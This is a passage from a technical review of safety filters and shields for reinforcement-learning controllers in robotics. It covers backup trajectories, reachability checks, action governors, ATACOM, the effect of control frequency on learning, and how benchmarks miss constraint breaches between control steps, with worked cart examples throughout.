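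The choice of base set matters too. If the backup policy only brings the cart to a stop, the command has no effect on h_b when the cart is standing still, so the filter is inactive. A cart at rest against the wall may then accelerate into it for a whole control period. PS2-RL avoids this by putting the base set well inside the limits. In the lane task, it extends only 21 cm to either side of the middle. If the cart's backup policy similarly has to back away from the wall, the filter also compares the backup trajectory with the limits a moment later. Checking 20 ms ahead with α = 4, it requires a cart at rest against the wall to accelerate away at 0.96 m/s² or more.

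The filter also approximates by checking the backup trajectory only once per control period, at 21 points for the lane robot and 101 for the quadrotor. A backup trajectory that briefly crosses a limit between two points would pass the check.

None of these tests involved tracking error. The simulated quadrotor reaches its commanded thrust and rotation rates immediately, and the filter uses the same equations as the simulator. The rotation commands go up to 18 radians per second, and at that rate a 10 ms delay would leave a real quadrotor about 10° behind its commanded attitude. At the air hockey arm's violation rate, about ten of the 10,000 episodes in each task would have contained a breach. PS2-RL had none, but it was tested without tracking error. The paper leaves uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

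### Checking a whole plan

In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard* (Shao et al., 2021), the policy chooses a short trajectory instead of a single command. A few numbers, such as a target speed and direction, describe each trajectory. Before training, the method computes the reachable set of the robot as it follows these trajectories, including the tracking controller's error.

During training and use, the policy picks a trajectory, and the shield checks whether the corresponding part of the reachable set touches an obstacle. If it does, the shield looks for a safe one. Every plan ends with a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, so if the shield finds no safe new plan in time, the robot finishes the previous one. This is like a backup trajectory, except that the check already covers the tracking error and the time between updates.

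Suppose each of the cart's plans is to drive at a speed p for half a second and then brake at 1 m/s². If the tracking error is at most 5 cm, a plan is safe if

p/2 + p²/2 + 0.05 ≤ d

At 1 m from the wall, the cart's chosen speed can be at most 0.97 m/s, compared with 1 m/s with perfect tracking. The tracking controller can run at any rate, provided the 5 cm includes that rate's effect. The shield also has half a second to check the next plan, far longer than the 20 ms between the air hockey policy's actions.

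As with FaSTrack, the guarantee depends on a bound on the tracking error, but here the bound only has to hold for the planned trajectories, not for every motion that FaSTrack's simple planning model allows. The robot must also detect obstacles far enough away to check a complete plan. Shao and colleagues tested the method in simulation among static obstacles on three robots, including a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

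### Reachable sets that depend on the command

A shield for single commands can also check a reachable set. The simplest such shield computes the set for the policy's command and rejects the command if the set touches an obstacle. Finding the nearest safe command, however, requires knowing how the set changes with the command.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) represents this dependence with polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor that can take any value from −1 to 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of these factors, so it can describe curved sets and how the command affects them.

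For example, let a cart hold a speed between 0 and 1 m/s for 20 ms. Write the speed as 0.5 + 0.5a metres per second and the time as 10 + 10b milliseconds, where a and b both lie between −1 and 1. The distance travelled, in millimetres, is

5 + 5a + 5b + 5ab

This expression describes the whole motion because b covers every moment of the control period. If the wall is 12 mm away, the expression stays at or below 12 for every b as long as a is at most 0.2, which allows speeds up to 0.6 m/s. This limit is exact, since a cart moving at 0.6 m/s travels 12 mm in 20 ms. An ordinary zonotope cannot contain the product ab and would have to replace it with a separate factor. The shield would then have to assume the worst value of that factor and would allow only 0.2 m/s.

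The shield of Kochdumper and colleagues uses such expressions to find the safe command closest to the policy's. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the safe commands may form two separate groups with unsafe ones in between. The shield therefore uses mixed-integer optimisation, in which some unknowns are whole numbers that select a group. This is harder to solve than a barrier filter's quadratic program.

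The reachable set can also include the effects of process noise and measurement errors, so the guarantee still holds when they occur. Kochdumper and colleagues also account for moving obstacles, the robot's size and limits on its commands. They demonstrate the method on several benchmark systems, including high-dimensional ones. To cover tracking error, the model must include the tracking controller, or the modelled noise must be large enough to represent that controller's error. Larger noise makes the reachable set wider and the shield more conservative.

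### Computing the safe states in advance

The robust action governor does most of its computation before the machine starts. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a discrete-time model with a different linear rule in each region of the state space. The model allows for uncertain parameters and bounded disturbances.

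The computation starts with all states that satisfy the constraints. It then removes every state from which no command can keep the next state in the set for all permitted errors, and repeats this on the smaller set that remains. After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the machine can stay within its constraints for at least k updates. At run time, the governor takes the commands that keep the machine in the final set and chooses the one closest to the policy's command. Under a technical condition on the sets, such a command exists at every update.

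Computing the final set may take infinitely many rounds, so in practice Li and colleagues stop after a large number. Each round removes states from the set, so stopping too early can leave unsafe ones in. At 50 Hz, the cart needs 50 updates and 50 cm to brake from 1 m/s. After 25 rounds, the set still includes the state where the cart is moving at 1 m/s only 37.5 cm from the wall, because a braking cart won't hit the wall within the next 25 updates, even though it will hit it later.

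The governor covers bounded tracking errors if the designer includes them among the disturbances, but it guarantees safety only at the updates. The system can still break a constraint between updates unless the designer also adds a margin. The governor has to solve a mixed-integer problem at each update, which may be too slow or too difficult to certify for some safety-critical machines. Li and colleagues therefore also train a neural network to imitate the governor. They acknowledge that this network may break the constraints, and suggest using it where small violations are tolerable. Their test system is a mass on a spring that has to slow down as it approaches the ends of its range.

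Brorholt and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compute a shield for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a bouncing ball. They divide the state space into a grid of cells and simulate each action from several points in every cell to see which cells it can lead to. They then remove any cell from which no action avoids danger, and repeat this until there are no more to remove. The shield is a table of the actions permitted in each cell.

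Looking up an action in this table takes almost no time. But a few points cannot represent every state in a cell, so Brorholt and colleagues can offer only statistical evidence of safety. The table also grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 100 intervals per variable, the cart's position and speed give 10,000 cells, while the quadrotor in the PS2-RL tests would need 10²⁰ cells.

### What the extra protection costs

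These are the distances from the wall at which the different checks would still allow the cart to approach at a given speed. The cart has a top speed of 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s²:

| Check | At 0.5 m/s | At 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Backup trajectory with full braking | 12.5 cm | 50 cm |
| Robust action governor, no disturbances | 12.5 cm | 50 cm |
| Half-second plan, then braking, with 5 cm of tracking error | 42.5 cm | 105 cm |
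| Implicit safe set, 50 Hz | 52 cm | 102 cm |

The first two distances are as short as they can be, because the cart needs 12.5 cm and 50 cm to stop. Most of the extra distance for the plan comes from committing the cart to a speed for half a second. If each plan lasted a tenth of a second, the cart would need only 65 cm at 1 m/s, but the shield would have to check each new plan five times as fast.

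Backup trajectories can come close to this ideal on more complicated machines too. The PS2-RL paper used a grid to compute the largest possible set of recoverable states for the lane robot at 5 m/s. A learned backup policy with a 3-second horizon could recover from 98% of them. The main tests used only a 1-second horizon, because a longer one adds constraints to the quadratic program.

PS2-RL is also fast enough for real-time use. On a V100 graphics processor, choosing a command took 0.34 ms for the lane robot and 0.62 ms for the quadrotor, about 1% and 3% of their control periods. Adding two walls to the quadrotor task increased the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 but the computing time by only 32%. Training the backup policy took 14 minutes for the lane robot and 40 for the quadrotor. Training the task policies took about 4 and 13 hours, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on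 how well that training goes.

The implicit safe set shield has run on a four-legged robot with far more state variables (80 compared with 10), but each search took hundreds of milliseconds. Its safety function is specific to avoiding obstacles in a plane, so the extra state variables slow the simulation without making the safety condition much more complicated.

A shield with no spare distance depends heavily on its model. If the cart's brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes, a cart that is 50 cm from the wall at 1 m/s will hit it at 0.32 m/s, even with full braking. The backup filter would usually start braking earlier and correct its prediction at each update, so the impact would often be gentler. A cart that follows the half-second plan from 105 cm away has 55 cm left when it starts to brake and hits the wall at 0.1 m/s, because the weaker brakes cause slightly more error than the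 5 cm the plan allows. With the implicit safe set, the cart stops in time if it brakes fully from 1.02 m, although that method makes no explicit allowance for weak brakes.

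## How often should the policy, the safety filter and the motor controller run?

Shortening the control period T reduces discretisation error, but it makes a policy harder to train and leaves less time to compute a safe action. Most designers therefore run the policy more slowly than the layers below it.

### Why short periods make learning harder

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate two quantities. The value V(x) is the total future reward the policy earns from state x. The action value Q(x, a) is the total if the machine takes action a for one control period and then follows the policy. The algorithms improve the policy by favouring actions with a higher Q.

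Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that Q stops distinguishing between actions as T shrinks. Suppose the machine moves according to dx/dt = F(x, a) and earns reward at the rate r(x, a). In one period it earns about r(x, a)T and moves by about F(x, a)T. If γ is the discount factor for one second, then

Q(x, a) ≈ V(x) + T [r(x, a) + ∇V(x) · F(x, a) + V(x) ln γ]

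The action appears only inside the brackets, and T multiplies everything in them. In the limit, Q equals V for every action.

Take a cart that accepts speed commands of up to 1 m/s and is 1 m from a target. It pays a cost at a rate equal to its distance from the target, without discounting. Driving straight there costs 0.5 in total. If the cart drives away at full speed for one period and only then turns round, the extra cost is 2T + T²:

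| Control frequency | Extra cost of one wrong action | Share of the total | Extra cost divided by T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 0.21 | 42% | 2.1 |
| 50 Hz | 0.040 | 8% | 2.02 |
| 1,000 Hz | 0.0020 | 0.4% | 2.001 |

A network that estimates the total to within 2% can distinguish the best action from the worst at 50 Hz but not at 1,000 Hz. Smaller mistakes are harder to detect, since driving at 0.9 m/s instead of 1 m/s for one period changes the total by only 0.002 even at 50 Hz.

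Raising the control frequency also weakens random exploration. If the cart chooses at random between full speed forwards and full speed backwards in each period, it typically ends up 14 cm from its starting point after one second at 50 Hz, but only 3 cm away at 1,000 Hz. More frequent random choices cancel out more completely. Tallec and colleagues prove that, as the control period approaches zero, a policy that sometimes replaces its action with an independent random one behaves like a policy with no randomness. They instead use noise that stays correlated over a time set in seconds, so the cart keeps drifting the same way for a while at any control frequency.

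Some settings are counted in steps, so the time they cover also depends on T. A discount factor of 0.99 per step gives a planning horizon of about 100 steps, which is 2 seconds at 50 Hz and 0.1 seconds at 1,000 Hz. A memory of the last million steps covers five and a half hours at 50 Hz and 17 minutes at 1,000 Hz.

### Algorithms for short periods

The last column of the table suggests a repair, which Baird proposed in 1994. The algorithm can learn the advantage rate

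A(x, a) = (Q(x, a) − V(x)) / T

which settles at a finite value as T shrinks and still ranks the actions. Tallec and colleagues turned this into a method for neural networks called Deep Advantage Updating. It also makes the learning rate proportional to T. They prove that if the learning rate shrinks more slowly than T, the network's parameters can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short time, and if it shrinks faster, the network learns nothing.

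The method was compared with DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns Q for continuous actions, on five simulated machines. With shorter periods, DDPG got worse on two of them and more erratic on a third, even with a corrected discount factor. The new method worked well across different periods on three machines. On a fourth, a two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah, its results still depended on T, and on the fifth they were too noisy to interpret.

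Random disturbances make the repair less effective. Over one period, an action changes the state in proportion to T, but random disturbances typically change it in proportion to √T. Dividing by T therefore leaves noise whose variance is 20 times larger at 1,000 Hz than at 50 Hz. Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State*, learn the advantage rate from several consecutive steps, because the effect of the actions grows faster than the noise over a longer interval. They report stable learning across a range of periods and noise levels, where existing algorithms were unreliable.

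Learning V and A together requires fitting two functions that must be consistent with each other. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (Zhu, 2026) redefines the action value so that one function is enough and the differences between actions do not vanish as the control period T shrinks. Its error bounds do not get worse as T shrinks, but they assume unlimited data and random noise in every state variable, and a robot arm's joint angles have hardly any such noise.

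Theorists are still working on the problem. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) looks for conditions under which learning stays fast as decisions become more frequent, even though the signal shrinks and errors pass through more steps. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a related bias that depends on the sampling frequency. It arises because some algorithms assume that a random policy's actions average out continuously, when the policy runs at discrete instants.

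Measuring more often does not always help learning either. In simulations, *Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) looked for the longest gap between measurements that still let the learner succeed in the fewest episodes. With little or no randomness in the environment, that gap was already longer than the shortest one tested, and it grew as randomness increased.

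### A slow policy above a fast correction

Most robots avoid the problem by choosing actions and correcting them for safety at different rates. The policy might choose a new action every 20 ms, which is long enough for the action to have a noticeable effect, while a lower-level safety correction runs every millisecond.

A slow policy also has drawbacks. According to *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026), a robot effectively stops at each position target when the targets are widely spaced, and smooth motion on real robots typically requires about 60 actions a second. But in the paper's tests, such dense actions made learning much harder for two of the policies, OFT and PI0.5, which then moved with pronounced jitter.

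It helps if each action describes a short path instead of a constant command. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compared controllers of this kind making decisions every 32 ms and every 128 ms. The paper's own method, FAOC, largely kept its performance at the slower rate, while the others lost more. The paper also describes the trade-off above, in which frequent decisions limit the damage from each poor one but make it harder to work out which decision led to the reward.

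In 2021, Liu and colleagues used the first version of ATACOM to test a slow policy with a faster correction. A simulated KUKA arm had to hit a puck while keeping its mallet exactly at table height and inside the table's edges. Other constraints limited the range of six joints and the height of two of the arm's links. The controller had a perfect dynamics model, which ruled out tracking error. The researchers also switched off collisions between the arm and the table, so the table could not hold the mallet up.

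The policy always ran at 50 Hz. Between its decisions, the controller kept the policy's last action but recomputed the torque and the error correction at every simulation step. The experiment varied the length of that step, with 25 training runs for each setting. The correction gain was 500 per second throughout. By the rule for the point on the circle, one correction multiplies an existing error by 1 minus the gain times the step:

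| Step | Correction rate | Gain × step | Error multiplied by | Learned to hit the puck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 50 Hz | 10 | −9 | no |
| 4 ms | 250 Hz | 2 | −1 | yes |
| 2 ms | 500 Hz | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 ms | 1,000 Hz | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

Liu and colleagues conclude that more frequent sampling and correction make violations smaller. They show the sizes only in box plots, on a logarithmic scale marked from 0.01 to 1. In their other tests of this task with the same learning algorithm, the largest violation during training was roughly 0.01 to 0.025 and the average was 0.0025 to 0.0045. If the largest violations were in the mallet's position, they were 1 to 2.5 cm.

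They attribute the failure at 20 ms to the correction term, which dominated the control action. The multiplier of −9 explains why. An error of 0.1 mm becomes 0.9 mm on the other side after one correction, then 8 mm, then 7 cm, until the arm's acceleration limit of 10 radians per second squared stops the growth. By then the correction is using all the acceleration, and the policy's action hardly affects the motion. At 4 ms the rule predicts an error that swings back and forth without shrinking, so this setting was at the limit of stability.

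The experiment therefore shows that 50 Hz is too slow for a gain of 500, not that it is too slow for safety corrections in general. A gain of 50 would have given a multiplier of zero at 20 ms, and in their two simpler tasks Liu and colleagues chose gains that made the product of gain and time step exactly 1. The 2024 arm also learned well with its whole control law running at 50 Hz, although it commanded velocities and did not have to hold the mallet at one exact height. Without the fast correction that the 2021 results support, sampling may have contributed more to the arm's remaining 0.1% of violations.

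### How fast is fast enough?

Liu and colleagues warned that ATACOM needs a higher control frequency when its slack function is steeper, and the cart approaching a wall shows how high. Close to the wall, ATACOM turns the policy's speed a into roughly aβ times the distance, where β is the steepness, so the cart behaves as if it had a barrier filter with α = aβ. The exponential function rises slightly faster than a straight line, which tightens the usual limit of 1 a little:

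aβT ≤ 0.9

At 1 m/s and 50 Hz, the cart cannot cross the wall if β is at most 45 per metre. At 100 Hz, the limit is 90 per metre.

The speed can be badly out of date well before that limit. If the cart is 2 cm from the wall at an update, the speed it holds is 4% too high by the end of the period with β = 2, 29% too high with β = 10, and more than two and a half times the correct speed with β = 30. A cart moving along a straight line only brakes late. On an arm with seven joints, such errors also change the proportions between the joint velocities and so tilt the direction of motion. (A steep function also makes the equations numerically ill-conditioned, which faster updates do not cure.)

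Because of tracking error, running the filter faster helps little beyond a certain point. If the cart's speed lags its command by 50 ms, α can be at most 5 per second. A control period of 200 ms would then satisfy αT ≤ 1, so the remaining reasons to run the filter faster are curved boundaries and the risk of braking one period late. At 1 m/s, raising the filter's rate from 50 to 1,000 Hz cuts the distance travelled between updates from 2 cm to 1 mm, but the cart still trails its commanded position by 5 cm.

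The motor controller should therefore usually be the fastest layer, because it reduces the lag. To correct speed errors at a rate of 200 per second, which gives a lag of 5 ms, it must update at least 200 times a second to avoid overshooting. With this lag, the filter can use α up to 50 per second. However, no update rate helps a filter whose command no longer affects h, like the filter that left its safe set at 1,000 Hz.

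### The time needed to compute a safe action

The filter has to finish its calculation within its own control period. While it calculates, the machine keeps executing the old command, so computing time also acts as a delay. By the earlier rule for delay, a cart that starts from rest stays on the safe side if α times the delay is at most 0.37. Applied to the computing times reported for the methods in earlier sections, this gives:

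| Method | Computing time | Highest possible rate | Largest α with this delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program for a humanoid, Muraccioli and colleagues | 0.35 ms | 2,900 Hz | 1,050 per second |
| Backup trajectory for a quadrotor, PS2-RL | 0.62 ms | 1,600 Hz | 590 per second |
| Simulator search with 2 commands, Zhao and colleagues | 76 ms | 13 Hz | 4.8 per second |
| Simulator search with 12 commands, Zhao and colleagues | 461 ms | 2 Hz | 0.8 per second |

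The methods ran on different computers (PS2-RL used a large graphics processor), so only large differences in run time are meaningful. Looking ahead is slow when a method tries many candidate commands in a general-purpose simulator, but PS2-RL simulates a whole backup trajectory in well under a millisecond.

ATACOM's closed-form law needs only matrix decompositions and multiplications, whereas a quadratic program usually requires an iterative solver. On a simulated quadrotor, Liu and colleagues found ATACOM faster than a barrier filter with a quadratic program, but it saved only 7 minutes of a 5-hour training run because the learning algorithm did most of the computing. The closed form also helps a controller with a deadline. If no command satisfies every condition, the quadratic program returns nothing, while ATACOM returns the command that comes closest to satisfying them all, though that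 command may still be unsafe.

Learning also needs some of the same computing time. When Liu and colleagues trained the real arm, they could not update the networks after every step as they had in simulation, so they waited until the end of each episode and then made one update for each step.

### Letting the policy choose when to act

A fixed rate is wasteful when the machine is far from its limits. The cart that needs 50 cm to stop from 1 m/s can safely hold that speed for half a second when it is 1 m from the wall, but for only 20 ms when it is 52 cm away. If d is the distance and a the braking limit, the longest safe hold is

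τ ≤ (d − v²/(2a)) / v

A self-triggered controller works out its next update time in advance. Unlike the event-triggered controller of Bahati and colleagues, it does not have to monitor the machine between updates.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained policies that choose both a command and how long to hold it. To save communication and computing, the reward favours long holds. The policy can choose from eight hold times, ranging from τ_min to eight times τ_min. Each task is to keep a machine near a balance point, such as keeping a pendulum upright or a quadrotor hovering.

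A shield checks each choice by predicting the critical angle q at the end of the hold:

q_next ≈ q + τ dq/dt + (τ²/2) d²q/dt²

If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the shield replaces the command with one from a backup controller and shortens the hold to τ_min. The backup is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which multiplies the state by a fixed gain matrix, u = −Kx. The threshold is below the angle at which the backup would reach its actuator limit (1.9° below for the pendulum).

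The certificate concerns the backup. Haroon and colleagues measure the distance from balance by V(x) = xᵀPx, a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables. (This V is not the value function above.) If the controller holds the backup command for a time τ, a linear model of the machine gives x_next = M(τ)x, where M is a matrix that they can calculate exactly. V does not rise from one update to the next, whatever the state, if and only if the matrix

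P − M(τ_min)ᵀ P M(τ_min)

has no negative eigenvalues. They checked this numerically and confirmed it for the pendulum, a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole) and a quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane.

A machine with one state variable shows what the condition means. Let x be its distance from balance, with dx/dt = 4x + u, so that it falls over at roughly the pendulum's pace. With the backup u = −8x, holding the command for a time τ gives

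x_next = (2 − e^(4τ)) x

After a 50 ms hold, 78% of x remains. The backup reduces x for any hold shorter than 275 ms. After a 397 ms hold, the machine is on the other side of its balance point and almost three times as far from it as when the hold began.

This certificate applies only to the linear model and assumes that the backup stays within its actuator limits. Haroon and colleagues also note that V can fall while one component of the state grows, so the certificate does not imply that the angle stays below the threshold. The policy's own commands are checked only by predicting the angle at the end of the hold. If a pendulum has the same angle at both ends of a 0.4 s hold and accelerates at 1 radian per second squared in between, it moves up to 1.1° beyond that angle during the hold.

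These are the average hold times in simulation, compared with a classical rule that applies the LQR command and picks the longest hold for which V is predicted to fall fast enough:

| Machine | Shortest hold | Classical rule | Learned policy | Longest hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50 ms | 202 ms | 397 ms | 400 ms |
| Cart-pole | 40 ms | 212 ms | 308 ms | 320 ms |
| Planar quadrotor | 40 ms | 80 ms | 281 ms | 320 ms |
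| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 40 ms | 40 ms | 302 ms | 320 ms |

The learned policies balanced the first three machines for the full 50 seconds. The LQR controller failed within 1.1 to 2.4 seconds on average when it ran at a fixed interval equal to the learned policy's average. Haroon and colleagues conclude that such long holds are safe because the timing adapts.

The results only partly support that. The pendulum policy's average hold was 397 ms and the maximum was 400 ms, so the policy chose the longest hold at least 94% of the time. The LQR gains were also designed for continuous feedback. In the example with one variable, the gentler command u = −5x would leave only 3% of x after the same 397 ms. Haroon and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they fixed the hold time and the policy learned only the command. This failed on the pendulum, where the shield had to take over in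 81% of steps. But the cart-pole did almost as well as with variable timing, and the planar quadrotor's average hold was only about 4% shorter.

Long holds also let the machines drift further from their targets. When the results are converted to typical deviations over the 50 seconds, the pendulum was about 5° off balance with the learned policy and 0.2° with the classical rule. The planar quadrotor was 37 cm from its target position with the learned policy, compared with 2 cm under the classical rule. These deviations are acceptable if the goal is to save communication, but the quadrotor would have broken a hard limit 30 cm from its target.

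The shield helped during training as well as afterwards. Without it, the average hold fell to 266 ms on the pendulum and 167 ms on the cart-pole, and the planar quadrotor strayed three times as far. Replacing the shield with an adjustable penalty shortened the holds by 21 to 52%, and up to 35% of the planar quadrotor's steps broke the safety condition. A cart-pole 30% lighter than the modelled one stayed upright with the shield in place, but the shield intervened on 14% of steps and the average hold dropped to 201 ms.

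The three-dimensional quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its backup fails the certificate. With the command held for 40 ms, deviations in the worst direction grow by 19% per update. The backup is stable only if the hold is shorter than about 37 ms. The trained policy never triggered the shield, even with the quadrotor's mass changed by 30% in either direction, so the quadrotor's good record comes from the policy alone. If the policy had made a serious mistake, the shield would have handed control to a backup that could not keep the quadrotor stable.

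## How can one tell which cause produced a violation?

Papers on safe reinforcement learning may report the share of episodes with any breach, the share of time in breach, or the size of the largest breach. Many give a total cost, which is often just the number of control steps in breach. The same run can look safe or dangerous depending on the measure.

Suppose a cart must not cross a line on the floor. It drives for five episodes of 10 seconds, with 50 control steps a second, while a recorder stores its position 1,000 times a second. This is an invented log:

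| Episode | Time past the line | Largest breach | Control steps in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0 |
| 2 | 2 s | 1 mm | 100 |
| 3 | none | none | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 s | 30 mm | 5 |
| 5 | 0.01 s | 0.1 mm | 0 |

The cart crossed the line in 60% of its episodes but spent only 4.2% of its time past it. The largest breach was 30 mm, and the average cost was 21 per episode. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, classifies a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 evaluation episodes is below 25, so this cart is safe by that standard. If episode 4 had gone well, the largest breach would have been only 1 mm, but the average cost would still have been 20.

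Costs are also hard to compare between tasks. In CRAX, the cost of entering a hazard region increases with how deep the robot goes, but the cost of breaking a speed limit is the same however fast the robot is moving.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost over the whole of training divided by the number of steps. This includes the costs incurred while the policy was learning and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. The *Case Study* in the documentation for OmniSafe, a library of safe learning algorithms, therefore looks at both the largest violation during training and how often the cost stays within its limit.

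Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of any breach in an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. An average of 0.001 unsafe steps per episode therefore means that at most 0.1% of episodes contain a breach at a control step. An average of 25 puts no useful limit on that share, which can't exceed 100% anyway.

### Breaches that fall between the checks

Episode 5 adds nothing to the cart's cost because the breach began and ended between two control steps. If a breach can begin at any moment, a check every 20 ms detects a 10 ms breach half the time and a 1 ms breach one time in 20. The measured share of time in breach is still correct on average, since each short breach that is detected counts as a full 20 ms. But the measured share of episodes with a breach is too low, and so is the measured size of the largest breach.

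The timing is often not random, though. A discrete-time barrier condition keeps the machine safe at exactly the moments when the simulator checks it. If the simulator checks once per update, the earlier cart that strayed 2.5 mm past the wall between two safe updates would get a perfect safety score however many episodes were run.

The *safe-control-gym* benchmark (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) misses breaches between control steps because it defines and evaluates its constraints only at those steps. Its physics simulation advances 1,000 times a second, so with a 50 Hz controller the benchmark checks one state in 20. Yuan and colleagues compare controllers by the share of time in breach, which is the measure least distorted by the unchecked states if breaches occur at random times.

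Ray and colleagues' benchmark, Safety Gym, also returns its costs once per step. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends it with more robots and tasks, and by default runs ten physics steps for each action. CRAX also adds up one cost per step. A single cost could still cover all the physics states since the last action if the simulator kept the worst of them, so users have to check what the cost includes.

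One can test whether a simulator misses violations between control steps by driving a point-sized robot through the centre of a circular hazard 1 cm across, from many starting positions, at 2 cm per control step. If the simulator checks only once per control step, it will record no violation in about half the crossings. If it checks all ten physics steps, which are 2 mm apart, it will record a violation in every crossing.

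Constraint checks can also run outside the simulator. *Cost Function*, a documentation page for MASA, another safe learning library, describes constraints as wrappers around the environment. A wrapper receives the state only after the environment finishes a step, so it misses anything that happens during the step unless the environment reports it. Checks can also miss violations between points in space. CRAX's two-link arm task detects contact with a hazard by testing separate points along the links, so it misses a small overlap that falls between two points.

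These blind spots matter little for a policy that is allowed to violate a constraint for 25 steps per episode. They matter more for hard constraints, which researchers test on the same benchmarks. For example, *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on learning with hard constraints, takes its navigation and speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium.

To fix this, the simulator can return the smallest h from all the physics steps. This adds little computation because the simulator already computes the intermediate states. At 1,000 Hz, any breach that falls between two physics steps is usually negligible.

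### The evidence behind the 0.1%

It is unclear which episodes Liu and colleagues' 0.1% violation rate covers. Their figure caption defines the rate as the percentage of episodes with a breach throughout training, but in the text they report the 0.1% shortly after describing 3 million steps of training followed by a 1,000-episode evaluation. The caption is more explicit, so it is probably right.

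If the figure came from the evaluations, 0.1% would be one episode in 1,000, or five in total over the five training runs. Five breaches in 5,000 independent episodes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between 0.03% and 0.23%. If the figure came from training instead, and each episode lasted 200 steps, each run would have 15,000 episodes, about 15 of them with a breach. But the policy kept changing during training, so the rate would describe the learning process rather than the finished controller.

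No run separated the effect of low control frequency from that of tracking error. The seven versions of the arm differed only in the top speed assumed in ATACOM, and changing that speed affects both errors.

The attribution therefore rests on elimination. The assumed top speed was correct, so it did not cause the breaches. The lack of a feasible safe action can also be ruled out. All 21 limits are stationary and the model has no inertia, so according to the model the arm can always stay safe by standing still. Sampling and tracking are the obvious remaining candidates.

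The low-pass filter on the arm's actions is harder to rule out as a cause. It mixes each new action with its previous output, which delays the signal by 47 ms on average. Liu and colleagues say it acts on the "sampled actions", which suggests that it comes before ATACOM makes them safe. A filter there is harmless. If it came afterwards, most of each command would consist of joint velocities computed for earlier positions of the arm, and a faster or better tracking controller would not fix that.

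### Separating the two causes

An engineer can make a quick diagnosis from a detailed log, without new runs. The arm's interpolator produces a commanded position every millisecond, so the engineer can calculate h along both the commanded path and the actual one. If both paths leave the safe set, the command was wrong, which points to sampling if the model is accurate. If only the actual path leaves it, the arm failed to follow a safe command.

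This can be misleading when the two errors combine. Take a cart that starts from rest 10 cm from a wall, with α = 5 per second. It either follows its speed commands perfectly or lags behind them by 50 ms, and its filter updates either 1,000 or 10 times a second. These are the largest breaches:

| Filter rate | Perfect tracking | 50 ms lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | none | none |
| 10 Hz | none | 4.7 mm |

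Neither error causes a breach alone. With both, the cart is 7.4 mm from the wall at the last update before it crosses, and the filter commands 3.7 cm/s. That command is safe if the cart follows it exactly, because the cart would move only 3.7 mm in the next 100 ms. But the cart is still moving at 19 cm/s from earlier commands and slows down too late. Someone reading the log would therefore blame tracking, although either a faster filter or better tracking would have prevented the breach.

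An experiment on the simulated air hockey arm would have to vary the two errors separately and then together. It needs one trained policy that no longer learns, and the same starting positions in every run. The policy keeps choosing actions at 50 Hz, and only the rate at which ATACOM recomputes the safe joint velocities changes. For perfect tracking, the simulator moves the joints exactly as commanded instead of calculating torques:

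| Runs | ATACOM's period | Tracking | Likely cause of any breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 ms | perfect | an error in the constraints or the software |
| Sampling only | 2, 5, 10 and 20 ms | perfect | sampling |
| Tracking only | 1 ms | the normal controller, then weaker gains or added delay | tracking |
| Combined | 2, 5, 10 and 20 ms | each of the above | either error, or the two together |

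Every run should log all 21 constraints at every physics step, with the size and duration of each breach. The physics step must stay the same throughout, or a change in the simulation's accuracy could look like an effect of the control period. Some simulators make this easy, such as Isaac Lab, whose source code has separate settings for physics step length and the number of physics steps per control step.

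The correction gain λ also has to be well below 100 per second, or the 20 ms runs would fail because the correction is unstable, as in the step-size experiment on the 2021 arm. That experiment was the closest to the sampling-only runs here, but it used newly trained policies for each setting and had no runs with tracking error.

Even with the same starting positions, the runs will soon diverge, because a tiny change in how the mallet hits the puck changes where the puck goes. An engineer can first replay a recorded sequence of the policy's actions, which makes the settings directly comparable, and then let the policy react as it would in use.

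The experiment needs about 47,000 independent episodes per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the breach rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. This is practical in simulation. Tomilin and colleagues report about 340,000 steps a second for a simulated humanoid on one graphics processor, and at that speed 47,000 episodes of 200 steps would take about half a minute. The smallest h in each episode is more informative than a count of breaches, because it shows how close the arm came to its limits even in safe episodes.

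An engineer can't eliminate tracking error on a real robot, but can deliberately increase discretisation error by lengthening the control period, or tracking error by delaying the commands, and compare how quickly violations increase. To keep the test harmless, the software can enforce artificial limits a few centimetres inside the real ones and count breaches of those.

### How little a clean record proves

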